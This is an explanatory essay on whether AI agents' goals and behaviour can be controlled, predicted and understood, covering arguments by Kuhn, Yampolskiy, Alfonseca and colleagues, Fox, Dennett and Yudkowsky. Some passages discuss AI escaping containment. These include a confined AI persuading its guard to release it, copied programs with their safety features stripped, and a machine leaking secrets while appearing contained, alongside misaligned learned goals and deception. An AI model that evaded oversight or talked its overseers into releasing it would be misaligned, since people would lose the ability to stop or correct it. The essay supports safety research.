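# Controlling, Predicting and Understanding an AI Agent's Goals

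## What control, prediction and understanding mean

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions that tend to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A chess program is a simple example. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and give it a task that takes many steps, such as repairing software. As these systems have grown more capable, researchers, companies and governments have asked whether people can control them. The question draws on the philosophy of mind, control engineering, the theory of computation and experiments on trained models, and these fields use the words "control", "prediction" and "understanding" in different ways.

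Understanding, predicting and controlling an AI system are different things, but public discussion tends to combine complaints about all three. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful systems, described digital minds that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic about the technology, but he writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI systems "are unpredictable and difficult to control". He supports both claims with a single list of behaviours, such as obsessions, sycophancy, laziness, deception and cheating. Not every item on the list supports both claims. A model that flattered every user would be easy to predict, but its developers might still find the habit hard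 to remove.

### Control, prediction and understanding

Control over an agent is the ability to bring its behaviour or goals into a chosen state and keep them there, including by stopping or correcting it. Someone walking a dog on a short lead has this kind of control, even if they can't predict where the dog will try to go next. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field for anticipating AI behaviour, similarly defines control as people's ability to stop a system, overrule its decisions and correct its actions whenever they choose. Control engineers call a system controllable if some series of inputs can drive it to any chosen state.

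Other writers mean much more by "control". *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty published statements of the "control problem" and related problems. Under one, highly intelligent systems must "remain strictly under human control". Another requires only that an AI produce good outcomes when someone runs it, which a benevolent AI could do even if nobody could switch it off.

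Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that authors often discuss loss of control at length without establishing what control is. Their own definition focuses on people rather than the machine. People are in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest. This is control over the outcome, which means that people can get the results they choose, whether or not they direct the agent themselves. People can have control over the outcome without control over the agent, or the reverse, so a claim that they are "losing control" needs to specify which kind. In its plainest sense, loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an agent, though some authors set a stricter test.

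Prediction means saying in advance what will happen, as a forecaster does who gives a 70% chance of rain. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* supplies a measure of how far this is possible. In simplified form, the unpredictability of a system is

*Q* = min E[*S*(*p̂*, *v*)].

Here *v* is the result that observers eventually record, for instance whether a self-driving car arrived safely. The forecast *p̂* gives a probability for each possible result, *S* is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets further from the recorded result, and E takes the average over many cases. The minimum is over every forecaster in some fixed family, with a fixed amount of data and computing power. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time and the penalty is the squared error. The best possible forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.7 every time and still has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3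 × 0.7² = 0.21, because the coin itself is random.

But much of what people call unpredictability is of another kind, which depends on who is forecasting. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average score, 62.5%. One system's performance varies with how winding the road is and another's varies with the fog, so a passenger with a map or a weather report can tell when to trust them. Two others show no pattern that a simple forecaster could use. By the paper's measure, a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, with *Q* equal to zero, so predictability alone is not a reason to use a system.

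Understanding an agent means knowing why it acts as it does, well enough to say what it would do if someone changed its situation or its workings. The owner of an old car may be able to predict that it will stall on cold mornings, but a mechanic who knows why it stalls can also say what a new fuel pump would do. Understanding does not always allow prediction, since a physicist who understands how dice tumble still cannot predict a throw. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* separates the two by timing. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, the paper focuses less on explaining the failure afterwards than on whether anyone could have anticipated it.

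### What one may try to predict

The claim that an agent is unpredictable is incomplete until we say what can't be predicted. There are at least three possibilities: the agent's next action, the outcome its actions will lead to, and the goal it is pursuing. For example, a taxi passenger who has given the address of the station can predict that the taxi will arrive there (outcome prediction) without knowing which turn it will take next (action prediction). Someone following the taxi can watch its indicator and predict each turn just before it happens, without knowing where the taxi is going.

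Unpredictable actions are often not a defect in an AI. People use AI partly to get outputs that they could not have produced themselves. If a Go program's owner could foresee its every move, the program would be no stronger than its owner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who regard prediction as the central problem of AI safety, accept this, but they reject the argument that nobody needs to know the next move of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as long as the move brings it closer to winning. Conversely, *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes narrow AI (built for one kind of task) as predictable in scope and behaviour but still able to have unpredictable results.

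Someone who knows an agent's goal, and knows that the agent is competent, can roughly predict the outcome. Both are necessary. For example, a weak chess program loses even though it aims at checkmate just as a strong one does.

### Three senses of "goal"

Loosely, a goal is what an agent's choices tend to bring about or are selected for. This definition covers three different things, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish in a discussion of utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how strongly an agent prefers them).

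A goal may be a summary of behaviour. In this sense, saying that rabbits desire carrots means only that they tend to eat them. The summary can't independently explain what rabbits do, because it adds nothing to the record of their behaviour. A goal may also be a state inside an agent, learned in training, that steers its choices. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that is trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers assume that it has learned to seek out the square, but it has learned to prefer red ground. When it gets access to red paint outside the labyrinth, it starts painting the ground. A robot with either goal would have passed the training. Finally, a goal may be a written specification, such as the temperature on a thermostat's dial or the formula that programmers wrote for an old-fashioned chess program, which it uses to score positions at every move.

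A trained neural network has no written goal beyond its training objective. The network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. During training, a separate program repeatedly feeds it examples, scores its outputs with a formula, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. In the first stage of training a language model, the formula measures how much probability the network gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Developers know this formula exactly because they wrote it. But the formula is part of the training program, and training leaves the network only with weights that happened to score well, which need not contain a copy of the formula.

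Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the error function known but uninteresting for prediction. Amodei makes a similar point when he compares training to "growing" something rather than "building" it. Developers also write instructions for finished models in ordinary language. These are specifications of a sort, but how a model responds to them depends on what it has learned.

Whether language models have goals in the learned, internal sense is partly an empirical question. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a list contains palindromes, and looked for an internal signal of the task it was about to start. They found this signal in 122 of the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Three tokens (short units of text) before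 the relevant code began, a description decoded from those heads matched the coming operation at least 90% of the time. When they transplanted the signal into an unfinished program in another language, the model carried out the same operation there in about 87% of cases. A second language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones.

This is good evidence for an internal state that precedes and guides action, but much weaker evidence for a lasting aim. The tasks came from the prompt, and the researchers say the model keeps re-reading the task description and comparing it with the progress so far, rather than carrying an intention forward. The 122 heads were also not the only route, since the model still did most of its tasks when the researchers cut those heads off from the text. It faltered only when they cut off 250.

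Even a well-measured goal has to be described, and the description can be more or less specific. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a tennis player who may want to win the match, win it by some margin, or win it within a set time. The paper argues that such goals are hard to tell apart, both for researchers who study behaviour and for those who probe internals.

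### Predicting by ascribing goals

People routinely predict things without knowing how they work, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of how they do it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he describes ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. Someone taking the physical stance works from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Someone taking the design stance reads the program and follows its instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex for their own designers to predict in this way.

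The remaining approach is the intentional stance. The opponent assumes that the machine has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and certain information (the rules, the position on the board), and works out the most rational move given both. People do the same with animals. Anyone who sees a mouse with a cat at one hole and cheese at another can predict that it will go towards the cheese, without having studied mice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies the idea to AI and illustrates it with a hibernating bear, which acts as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps an observer guess what bears will do as the climate warms.

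Dennett's definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system lets us explain and predict its behaviour. He thought the predictions would be the same whether we called them beliefs or used a more guarded term. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, arguing that if the ascription is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what a system does, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. This disagreement doesn't affect predictions about what the system will do.

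The method assumes that a system is well designed for its goals, so it fails where the design is poor. It also cannot foresee breakdowns, which only the physical stance reveals. Dennett admits that it is circular, because an observer infers beliefs by assuming desires and desires by assuming beliefs. With animals, the observer can start by assuming desires, since a creature shaped by natural selection presumably wants food and safety. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that language models offer no such starting point. Researchers disagree about what drives these models have, if any, and so must often guess at goals and beliefs together. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), good conduct becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because helpful behaviour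 can also serve other objectives.

Dennett also remarks that a person may change stance depending on the task. The intentional stance suits someone playing against a chess computer, the design stance suits someone redesigning it, and the physical stance suits someone repairing it. An opponent who correctly ascribes to the computer a desire to protect its queen can predict its next move, but hasn't learned which line of the program to change to control what it does.

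### Predictable and controllable

With the terms separated, it is easy to find a plain case for every combination of the two properties.

| | Controllable | Not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | A fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. Its owner can work out every reply in advance, and can edit or stop it. | An eclipse. Astronomers can give its time years ahead and can do nothing to prevent it. |
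| Unpredictable | A strong chess program on one's own computer. Its owner cannot name its next move but can switch it off. | An earthquake. Nobody can give its date, and nobody can call it off. |

Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can fully control advanced AI, gives an easy case that belongs in the top left cell. He says that a static noughts-and-crosses program is controllable, explainable and safe in every sense. The sunrise, an example from Chin and colleagues, belongs with the eclipse in the cell to the right. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever people do, and it would be odd to say that humanity controls it.

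A weaker player can predict that the chess program will win, but not which moves it will make. Its owner controls it by deciding whether it runs. If the same program ran on a distant server that the owner could not reach, it would belong in the right-hand column, even though its code would be unchanged. Controllability therefore depends on who is trying to control the agent and what means they have, just as predictability depends on the forecaster's resources.

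The table shows that the two properties are logically distinct, since each can occur without the other. This is a modest result, because an eclipse is not an agent and a chess program cannot interfere with its own off switch. Someone who relies on the switch is also relying on a prediction that it will work. The two properties may also tend to occur together in the systems that people actually build. *Keep the Future Human* suggests this when it describes predictability as higher in passive and obedient systems and lower in autonomous ones. The participants disagree about whether, in practice, people need one of these properties to have the other, and if so, how much of it.

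Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that prediction comes first, because nobody can know that an agent is safe without being able to predict whether its behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, holds that people who know an agent's goal and how competent it is can predict the outcome even when they cannot predict its actions. A third view descends from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics and treated control as regulation by feedback. On this view, people who can observe an agent and correct it as it acts have much less need to predict what it will do.

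## The view that prediction comes first

Anyone who tries to make an AI system safe wants its effects to stay within some acceptable range, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a target set. The set might contain every future in which humanity survives, or only those in which the system never lies to its operators. To know that a system is safe, people need a method for telling whether running it will lead to an outcome inside the set. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call finding such a method for future AI systems the prediction problem. They consider it more fundamental than either alignment (giving an AI goals that match people's own) or control.

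The argument is clearest for control. An operator with an off switch has to decide when to press it, and if the harm is fast, hidden or irreversible, deciding afterwards is too late. An engineer who runs an AI on a computer with no internet connection is predicting that it can do no damage from there. Alignment also involves prediction, because calling a system aligned is a claim about what it will work towards.

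The argument depends heavily on the word "know". A system might be harmless without anyone having had good grounds to expect it, just as a badly designed bridge may stand for a century. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would say that such a system turned out well but was not safe in the sense required, because nobody knew before deployment that it would be harmless. They are therefore claiming that nobody is entitled to rely on an AI without prediction, which is hard to dispute. This claim requires only outcome prediction, not action prediction.

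### Why knowing the goal is not a way round

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people can't find out the agent's goal first and then infer the outcome from it, because learning the goal already requires being able to predict the agent. They make this argument for each of the three senses of "goal".

If a goal is a summary of behaviour, then knowing that a system doesn't want to hurt people just means knowing that it doesn't tend to hurt them, which is what we were trying to find out. Predicting behaviour from goals is therefore circular if we simply assume that the summary covers future behaviour. The objection has less force if we infer the summary from a long record, as we infer that rabbits will eat carrots tomorrow. This is ordinary induction, which is weakest when a system enters situations unlike those on record.

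If a system learned its goal in training, people have to find out what it learned. Kuhn's shorter restatement of the case, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, gives two ways to do this. One is to run the system and watch it, which is fine for a chess program but not for a potentially dangerous one. The other is to use an independent method of prediction, which people lacked to begin with.

That leaves goals that programmers write into a system directly. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing such a goal would solve the prediction problem, but they call such goals a technological fantasy, because the most promising systems learn from data and have no written goal beyond their error function. They therefore deny only that anyone is in a position to know a goal that would let people predict what matters.

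Kuhn applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. He holds that this makes systems no more predictable, since nobody can know whether the feedback will carry over to the situations where safety matters. This claim is too strong, because if training teaches a model to refuse requests for poison recipes, its response to the next such request becomes easier to predict. But feedback doesn't provide assurance about unfamiliar situations, which are the ones Kuhn is worried about.

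Suppose, though, that someone could predict an agent's goal but not its behaviour. One argument holds that this person has given up control, because the agent's behaviour would then depend on its goal, and the outcome would depend on that goal being right. The goal would also have to be more exactly right as agents improve, since a capable agent can do more damage than a weak one by pursuing a slightly wrong goal. This is a good argument against starting an agent and leaving it unsupervised. But someone who relies on a predicted goal can also keep an off switch and correct the agent if the prediction is wrong. Each correction involves a new prediction about what the agent will want afterwards, but the person is still better off with several attempts than with one.

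### Predicting a smarter agent

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) claims to prove that people can't precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its final goals. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

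This argument is convincing for complete prediction by an unaided person. If a Go program's owner could foresee its every move, they could play as well as it does. They would have to do this unaided, because anyone with a copy of the program can find out its moves by running it, even if they are bad at Go.

However, the proof shows only that nobody can predict every decision correctly. It is consistent with a forecaster who is right 999 times in 1,000. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions that are better than random. He suggests that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between people and the AI, but he offers this as a simple heuristic, not a measurement. He also quotes the observation that an AI less competent than people may still surprise them by searching among options that people handle badly.

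His examples are game-playing systems such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Its developers didn't know what it would do on each turn and could predict only that it would try to win. They were right, which seems to support the other side. Yampolskiy answers that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe. Only the result matters in chess, but in the world people also care about what an agent does on the way, so they need to predict its side effects too.

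The argument can be made more precise with the idea of a world model, an agent's internal representation of how its environment works and what its actions would cause. If intelligence is the ability to act adaptively towards plausible goals in many settings, an intelligent agent needs a good world model, and more intelligent agents will generally have better ones. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the model affects the choice of action in a definite way. The agent estimates the value of a situation *s* as

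*v*(*s*) = E[*R* + γ*v*(*S′*)].

Here *R* is the next reward, *S′* is the situation that follows, and γ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over what might happen if the agent follows a given policy, or rule for choosing actions. The agent picks the policy with the highest value. A planning agent computes that average with its world model, so an observer needs to know what the model predicts to work out the agent's choice. But a less intelligent observer has a worse model, which can't reproduce those predictions. Prediction therefore gets harder as agents become more intelligent, and becomes impossible once an agent is intelligent enough.

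The weak step in the argument is the one about the observer, because a model can be worse overall but good enough about the part that matters. A patient who knows far less medicine than her doctor can predict that the doctor will put a broken arm in plaster, though she may have no idea which drug the doctor would choose for a rare disease. So the argument supports a more limited claim, that an agent's choices are hard to predict when they depend on knowledge the observer lacks.

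An observer might also make up for a cruder model by calculating faster or for longer. The reply is that the pressures that improve an agent's model also tend to make it fast and compact, and that artificial networks already run much faster than brains. This reply is plausible when the observer is one person working alone, but less so when it is a company that can run many copies of the agent in tests.

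An agent's estimates of value combine what it wants with what it believes, so the same reasoning can apply to them without applying to its goals. People sometimes extend it to goals because the estimates depend on the agent's model. But two chess programs may both aim at checkmate and still score the same position differently. As a program gets better, a novice will find its scores harder to guess, but its goal is as obvious as before.

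### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

In his later paper on controllability, Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving its own design, because a solution for that case would also cover the easier ones. Failure to control such a system would not prove that the easier cases are uncontrollable, and he leaves those for future work.

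Part of his argument is about what control would mean. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger is looking for a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy argues that neither end of this range gives people both safety and control. Literal obedience is dangerous, and people sometimes give malicious orders, but if the machine decides everything, people are no longer in charge, however well it treats them. He adds that losing control in this sense doesn't necessarily threaten humanity's existence.

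This shows a trade-off, but not that every point on the range is unacceptable. Most passengers would be happy with the car that pulls over safely, and would say they were in control of it. The argument also has little to do with prediction, since a passenger may know that the car is going to the gym.

The same is true of a proof Yampolskiy quotes about the "global" control problem, which is to keep every advanced AI from escaping human control. Suppose developers have proved one program safe. Someone else can copy it, remove the safety features and distribute the altered version so widely that nobody can recall it. The danger comes from what people do with the original program, even though that program is fully predictable.

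### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, take a different approach, using the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Turing machines can carry out any calculation that a real computer can, given enough time. Some programs eventually halt and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt.

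Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether there could be a similar procedure for safety. They call it Harm(*R*, *D*). It would take any program *R* and any input *D*, always finish, and correctly answer whether running the program on that input would harm people. A containment system could then allow a program to run only if the answer was no. To show that no such procedure exists, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine *T* and an input *I* and follows two instructions:

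1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Do something that harms people.

HaltHarm reaches its second instruction, and so hurts people, if and only if *T* halts. Anyone who could tell whether HaltHarm is harmful could therefore also tell whether *T* halts. This holds for every *T* and every *I*, so a test for harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This rules out a test that works for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it could simulate any Turing machine on any input and that it has at least one harmful action available. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that, in practice, people waiting for the containment algorithm to answer would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI.

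In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), written for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden point out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas developers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are otherwise pessimists, make the same point with calculators. Engineers build reliable ones even though there is no general method for telling whether any given program will behave like a calculator, because a program might do so only if some Turing machine halts.

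Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They note that formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has a desired property, works for highly restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way and still help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. Sevilla and Burden answer that an AI able to run any program need not run arbitrary ones, and that developers could build one that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons, and we don't call them unpredictable in principle.

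Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that it is up to developers to show this. They note that language models with an external memory can already simulate any Turing machine, and they see no promising strategy for building highly intelligent systems that cannot. But universality is less of an obstacle than this suggests, because developers can try to guarantee one fact about an outcome without predicting the rest. For example, a web browser runs whatever program a website sends it. Its makers cannot work out in advance what all those programs will calculate, but they can still design the browser to keep the programs away from the user's files.

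The theorem also depends on the absence of a time limit. No general method can determine whether a program will ever halt, but running it for a million steps shows whether it halts within that limit. If operators always shut an agent down after a fixed number of steps, the halting problem no longer makes a test impossible in principle. The test may still require far too much computation, and people may not be able to simulate the agent's surroundings well enough for the result to be informative.

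A useful test also doesn't have to be right about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. They don't distinguish between kinds of error, and all of the errors could be false alarms. A cautious inspector could approve only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. This inspector would reject many harmless programs but would never approve a harmful one, if the proofs covered everything that counts as harm. The theorem rules out only an inspector who also recognises every harmless program. It remains a serious worry that no highly capable AI would ever pass the cautious inspection. That may well be true of systems built like today's, but it doesn't follow from the halting problem.

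Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which in 1953 extended Turing's result about halting to other properties of programs. Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's inputs and outputs. It doesn't cover, for example, how many internal states a Turing machine has, which anyone can count.

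Fox argues that containment partly depends on a machine's workings. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then behave exactly like a contained machine. Its outputs would be the same, but anyone watching the tape would learn the secret. If containment means that a machine must not leak secrets while it works, Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a general test for containment is possible, and Fox considers the question open. This doesn't make a general harm test possible, because HaltHarm relies directly on the halting problem. Fox also agrees that containment is undecidable if it concerns only a machine's outputs.

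Fox suspects that no general test for containment exists, even under his own definition. He mentions experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and, in three of five, persuaded his guard to let him out. These experiments are a good reason not to trust human guards, but they are not evidence about what an algorithm can decide.

### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the halting problem leaves room for methods that work on particular systems. They therefore offer another argument, which they describe as more general but less rigorous, that there can be no such method for a highly intelligent agent either. It is based on deliberation, the process of making up one's mind by weighing reasons:

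1. An intelligent system can never be certain in advance how its own deliberation will turn out.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm worked on a highly intelligent agent, the agent could run it on itself and so learn for certain, in advance, the outcome of any deliberation that affects whether it will leave the target set.
3. Therefore there is no such algorithm.

They defend the opening premise mainly as an intuition. To know what you will decide, you have to go through the reasons, and until you have, you may still discover that your first guess was wrong. This seems to follow from what it is to be moved by reasons, so they don't think it is a quirk of human psychology.

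The intuition is plausible for the exact result of a deliberation but much less plausible for the kind of result. An accountant about to add up a column of even numbers doesn't know the total, but she knows it will be even. A chess program that considers only legal moves is certain to choose a legal one, however long it searches. A safety-prediction algorithm only has to give this kind of answer, since it predicts whether the outcome will fall in the target set, not which outcome it will be. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore need the stronger premise that an agent can't even know what *kind* of decision it will reach. That may be true of an agent willing to consider anything, but the argument was supposed to settle, among other things, whether developers can build capable agents that rule some options out.

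Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support their other premise with three claims. The first is that a prediction algorithm would reveal to the agent how its own deliberation will turn out. One objection is that safety doesn't require certainty, and an algorithm might predict only that an agent is very unlikely to hurt anyone. They concede that their argument does not work against such algorithms, so it applies only to provable safety. People often predict their own decisions with high probability. For instance, someone can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail.

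They also claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any procedure that is sufficiently simpler than itself. Developers might get round this by preventing the agent from running the algorithm, or from seeing its own source code, which the algorithm needs as input. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc, because nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that is incapable of learning some simple thing. But an agent can be capable of using the algorithm and still lack access to what it needs, just as I can read but can't read a letter locked in someone else's safe. Denying the agent access may be a hard security problem, but it involves no paradox about intelligence.

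Finally, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that a safety-prediction algorithm has to be simpler than the agent. If it were more complex, it might itself be generally intelligent, and people would then need another algorithm to predict *it*. They consider the idea of a "stupid but complex" predictor purely speculative. There are small examples, though, such as checking a noughts-and-crosses program by playing out every possible game, which takes no intelligence but much more calculation than the program ever does. Nobody knows how to do anything similar for a highly capable AI. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outside observer who knew enough about someone's brain could predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille, using much more computation than the choice itself takes. So an outsider could predict deliberation by brute force even if the person deliberating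 could not, and the obstacle would then be the amount of computation required.

In restating the view, Kuhn drops the argument as "inessential" to the main point. This seems right, because the claim that safety requires prediction doesn't depend on whether prediction is possible.

### How much certainty safety requires

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the possibility of probabilistic prediction isn't reassuring, because with so much at stake it isn't enough to show that an AI is plausibly safe. They want a prediction that provably falls within a known margin of error, and they know of no reliable way to produce one for systems that are likely to have general intelligence. This is a stronger objection than the self-prediction argument. An insurer can price a driver's risk without predicting any particular accident, but only because it has records of millions of similar drivers. There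 is no such record for a new and more capable kind of AI.

They also appeal to the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), often summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They infer that anything able to control an advanced AI without a provably sound prediction algorithm would have to be about as complex as the AI, and potentially as dangerous. But a regulator only has to model what it regulates, so how complex it must be depends on what people are trying to keep within bounds. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm by responding to the temperature, and it contains nothing like a copy of the room.

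Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, the only way to work out exactly what will happen is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the large-scale behaviour of such systems could still be predictable, and they built simpler automata that reproduced it without the small-scale details. Whether an AI agent will harm anyone might be predictable in the same way, or it might depend on the details that a coarse description leaves out. Nobody has shown that it is predictable in this way, but the impossibility arguments don't show that it isn't.

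One reader of Kuhn's restatement objected that most people working on alignment had given up on guarantees long ago. Kuhn replied that people should become more pessimistic, however pessimistic they already were, once they see that alignment requires predicting an AI's actions. How much more pessimistic depends on how precise those predictions have to be. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible, but that people can still aim for "Safer AI" because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

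Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare intelligence to fire, which people learned to use for particular tasks without making as much of it as possible. They say that if nobody can solve the prediction problem, safety research should turn to preventing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). They present this as a possibility to take seriously and decline to estimate the probability of catastrophe. They say their arguments should not discourage anyone from working on AI safety.

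## The view that outcomes can be foreseen when actions cannot

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. An editor rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author who wants to show what a much smarter character would do has to work it out first, and an author who could do that would be as smart as the character.

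Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. (Arbital was a website about mathematics and AI alignment, and Yudkowsky wrote for it.) For example, programmers who build a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its moves, at least without a machine's help.

Yampolskiy cites this principle to support his claim that advanced AI is unpredictable. Yudkowsky accepts the principle but thinks it describes only half of the observer's situation. He uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the whole situation, in which an observer becomes less sure of an agent's next action and more sure of the result as the agent gets better in some domain. When a chess program improves from beginner to master, a club player finds it harder to guess its moves but easier to guess who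 will win.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that the chess champion Garry Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would predict that either player would make the best move he himself could find. His belief that Kasparov is better is therefore a belief about how the game will end. It is vague, because an enormous number of final positions count as wins for Kasparov, but a draw or a loss would be evidence against it.

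### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

At the start of a chess game, White has 20 legal moves. An observer who knows the rules and little else might give each move a probability of 5%. These forecasts are calibrated, which means that things given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, because White will play exactly one of the 20 moves.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks each move at random, using the observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. The observer therefore makes the same forecast for either player's next move, 5% on each option, and the forecasts are equally well calibrated. But the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

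This seems odd, because a chess game consists entirely of moves. If the forecasts agree about every move, how can they disagree about the result? Imagine an artificial position in which one of the 20 moves wins, the other 19 lose, and the observer can't tell which is which. The probability of a win is

P(win) = Σ P(*m*) × P(win | the player chose *m*),

where the sum runs over all 20 moves. P(*m*) is 0.05 for both players. When RandomBlue chooses a move, its choice is no evidence that the move is good, so the second factor is also 0.05 and the total is 20 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 5%. When Deep Blue chooses a move, the choice shows that this is the winning one, assuming that its search is good enough to find it. The second factor is then 1 and the total is 100%. If a game contains three such positions in a row, RandomBlue gets through them once in 8,000 games and Deep Blue gets through every time.

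The observer's ignorance makes this possible. The rules of chess already determine which moves win, but nobody can do the calculation. Arbital describes this as a lack of "logical omniscience", which is knowing everything that follows from what one knows. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the value of every move, so they would learn nothing about a move's value from seeing Deep Blue choose it.

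Some readers of *Expected Creative Surprises*, a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky used an earlier version of the example, objected that this kind of calibration is too easy. Someone who gives heads and tails 50% each is calibrated in this sense even if the coin lands heads 99% of the time. That is true, but the example only requires the observer to make the same forecast for both players, however good or bad it is.

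Another reader proposed asking Kasparov himself how likely he was to play each move in every position, and building the random player from his answers. This player would be very strong, but it would probably still lose to Kasparov because it would occasionally make a mistake. If a forecaster knew the perfect move in every position, the random copy would play perfectly too. The difference in strength between a player and its random copy therefore depends on how much the forecaster doesn't know.

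### Surprising moves

Suppose Deep Blue makes a move that the observer had almost ruled out. Deep Blue chose it because its search rated it above every alternative. The alternatives may have been worse than they looked, but for such an unlikely move to rank first, it usually has to be much better than the observer thought. The observer should therefore become more confident of losing.

If RandomBlue makes the same move, the observer should conclude only that the random draw produced a bad move, and should expect to win sooner. Whether a surprise is good or bad news therefore depends on what produced it. Similarly, an engineer who watches a program do something strange can't tell from that alone whether the program has malfunctioned or found a method the engineer missed.

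### Goal and competence

The observer knows that Deep Blue, unlike RandomBlue, selects moves for their chance of winning and is good at finding strong ones. Knowing only that it is competent would not be enough to predict a win, since a strong player bribed to lose would be competent at losing.

The agent must also be competent enough for the task. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by only 3.5 points to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess. Someone who knew both players' goals exactly could still have been unsure before the match who would win. Under Vingean uncertainty, an observer can be nearly certain of the outcome only when the agent is much stronger than its opposition or faces few obstacles.

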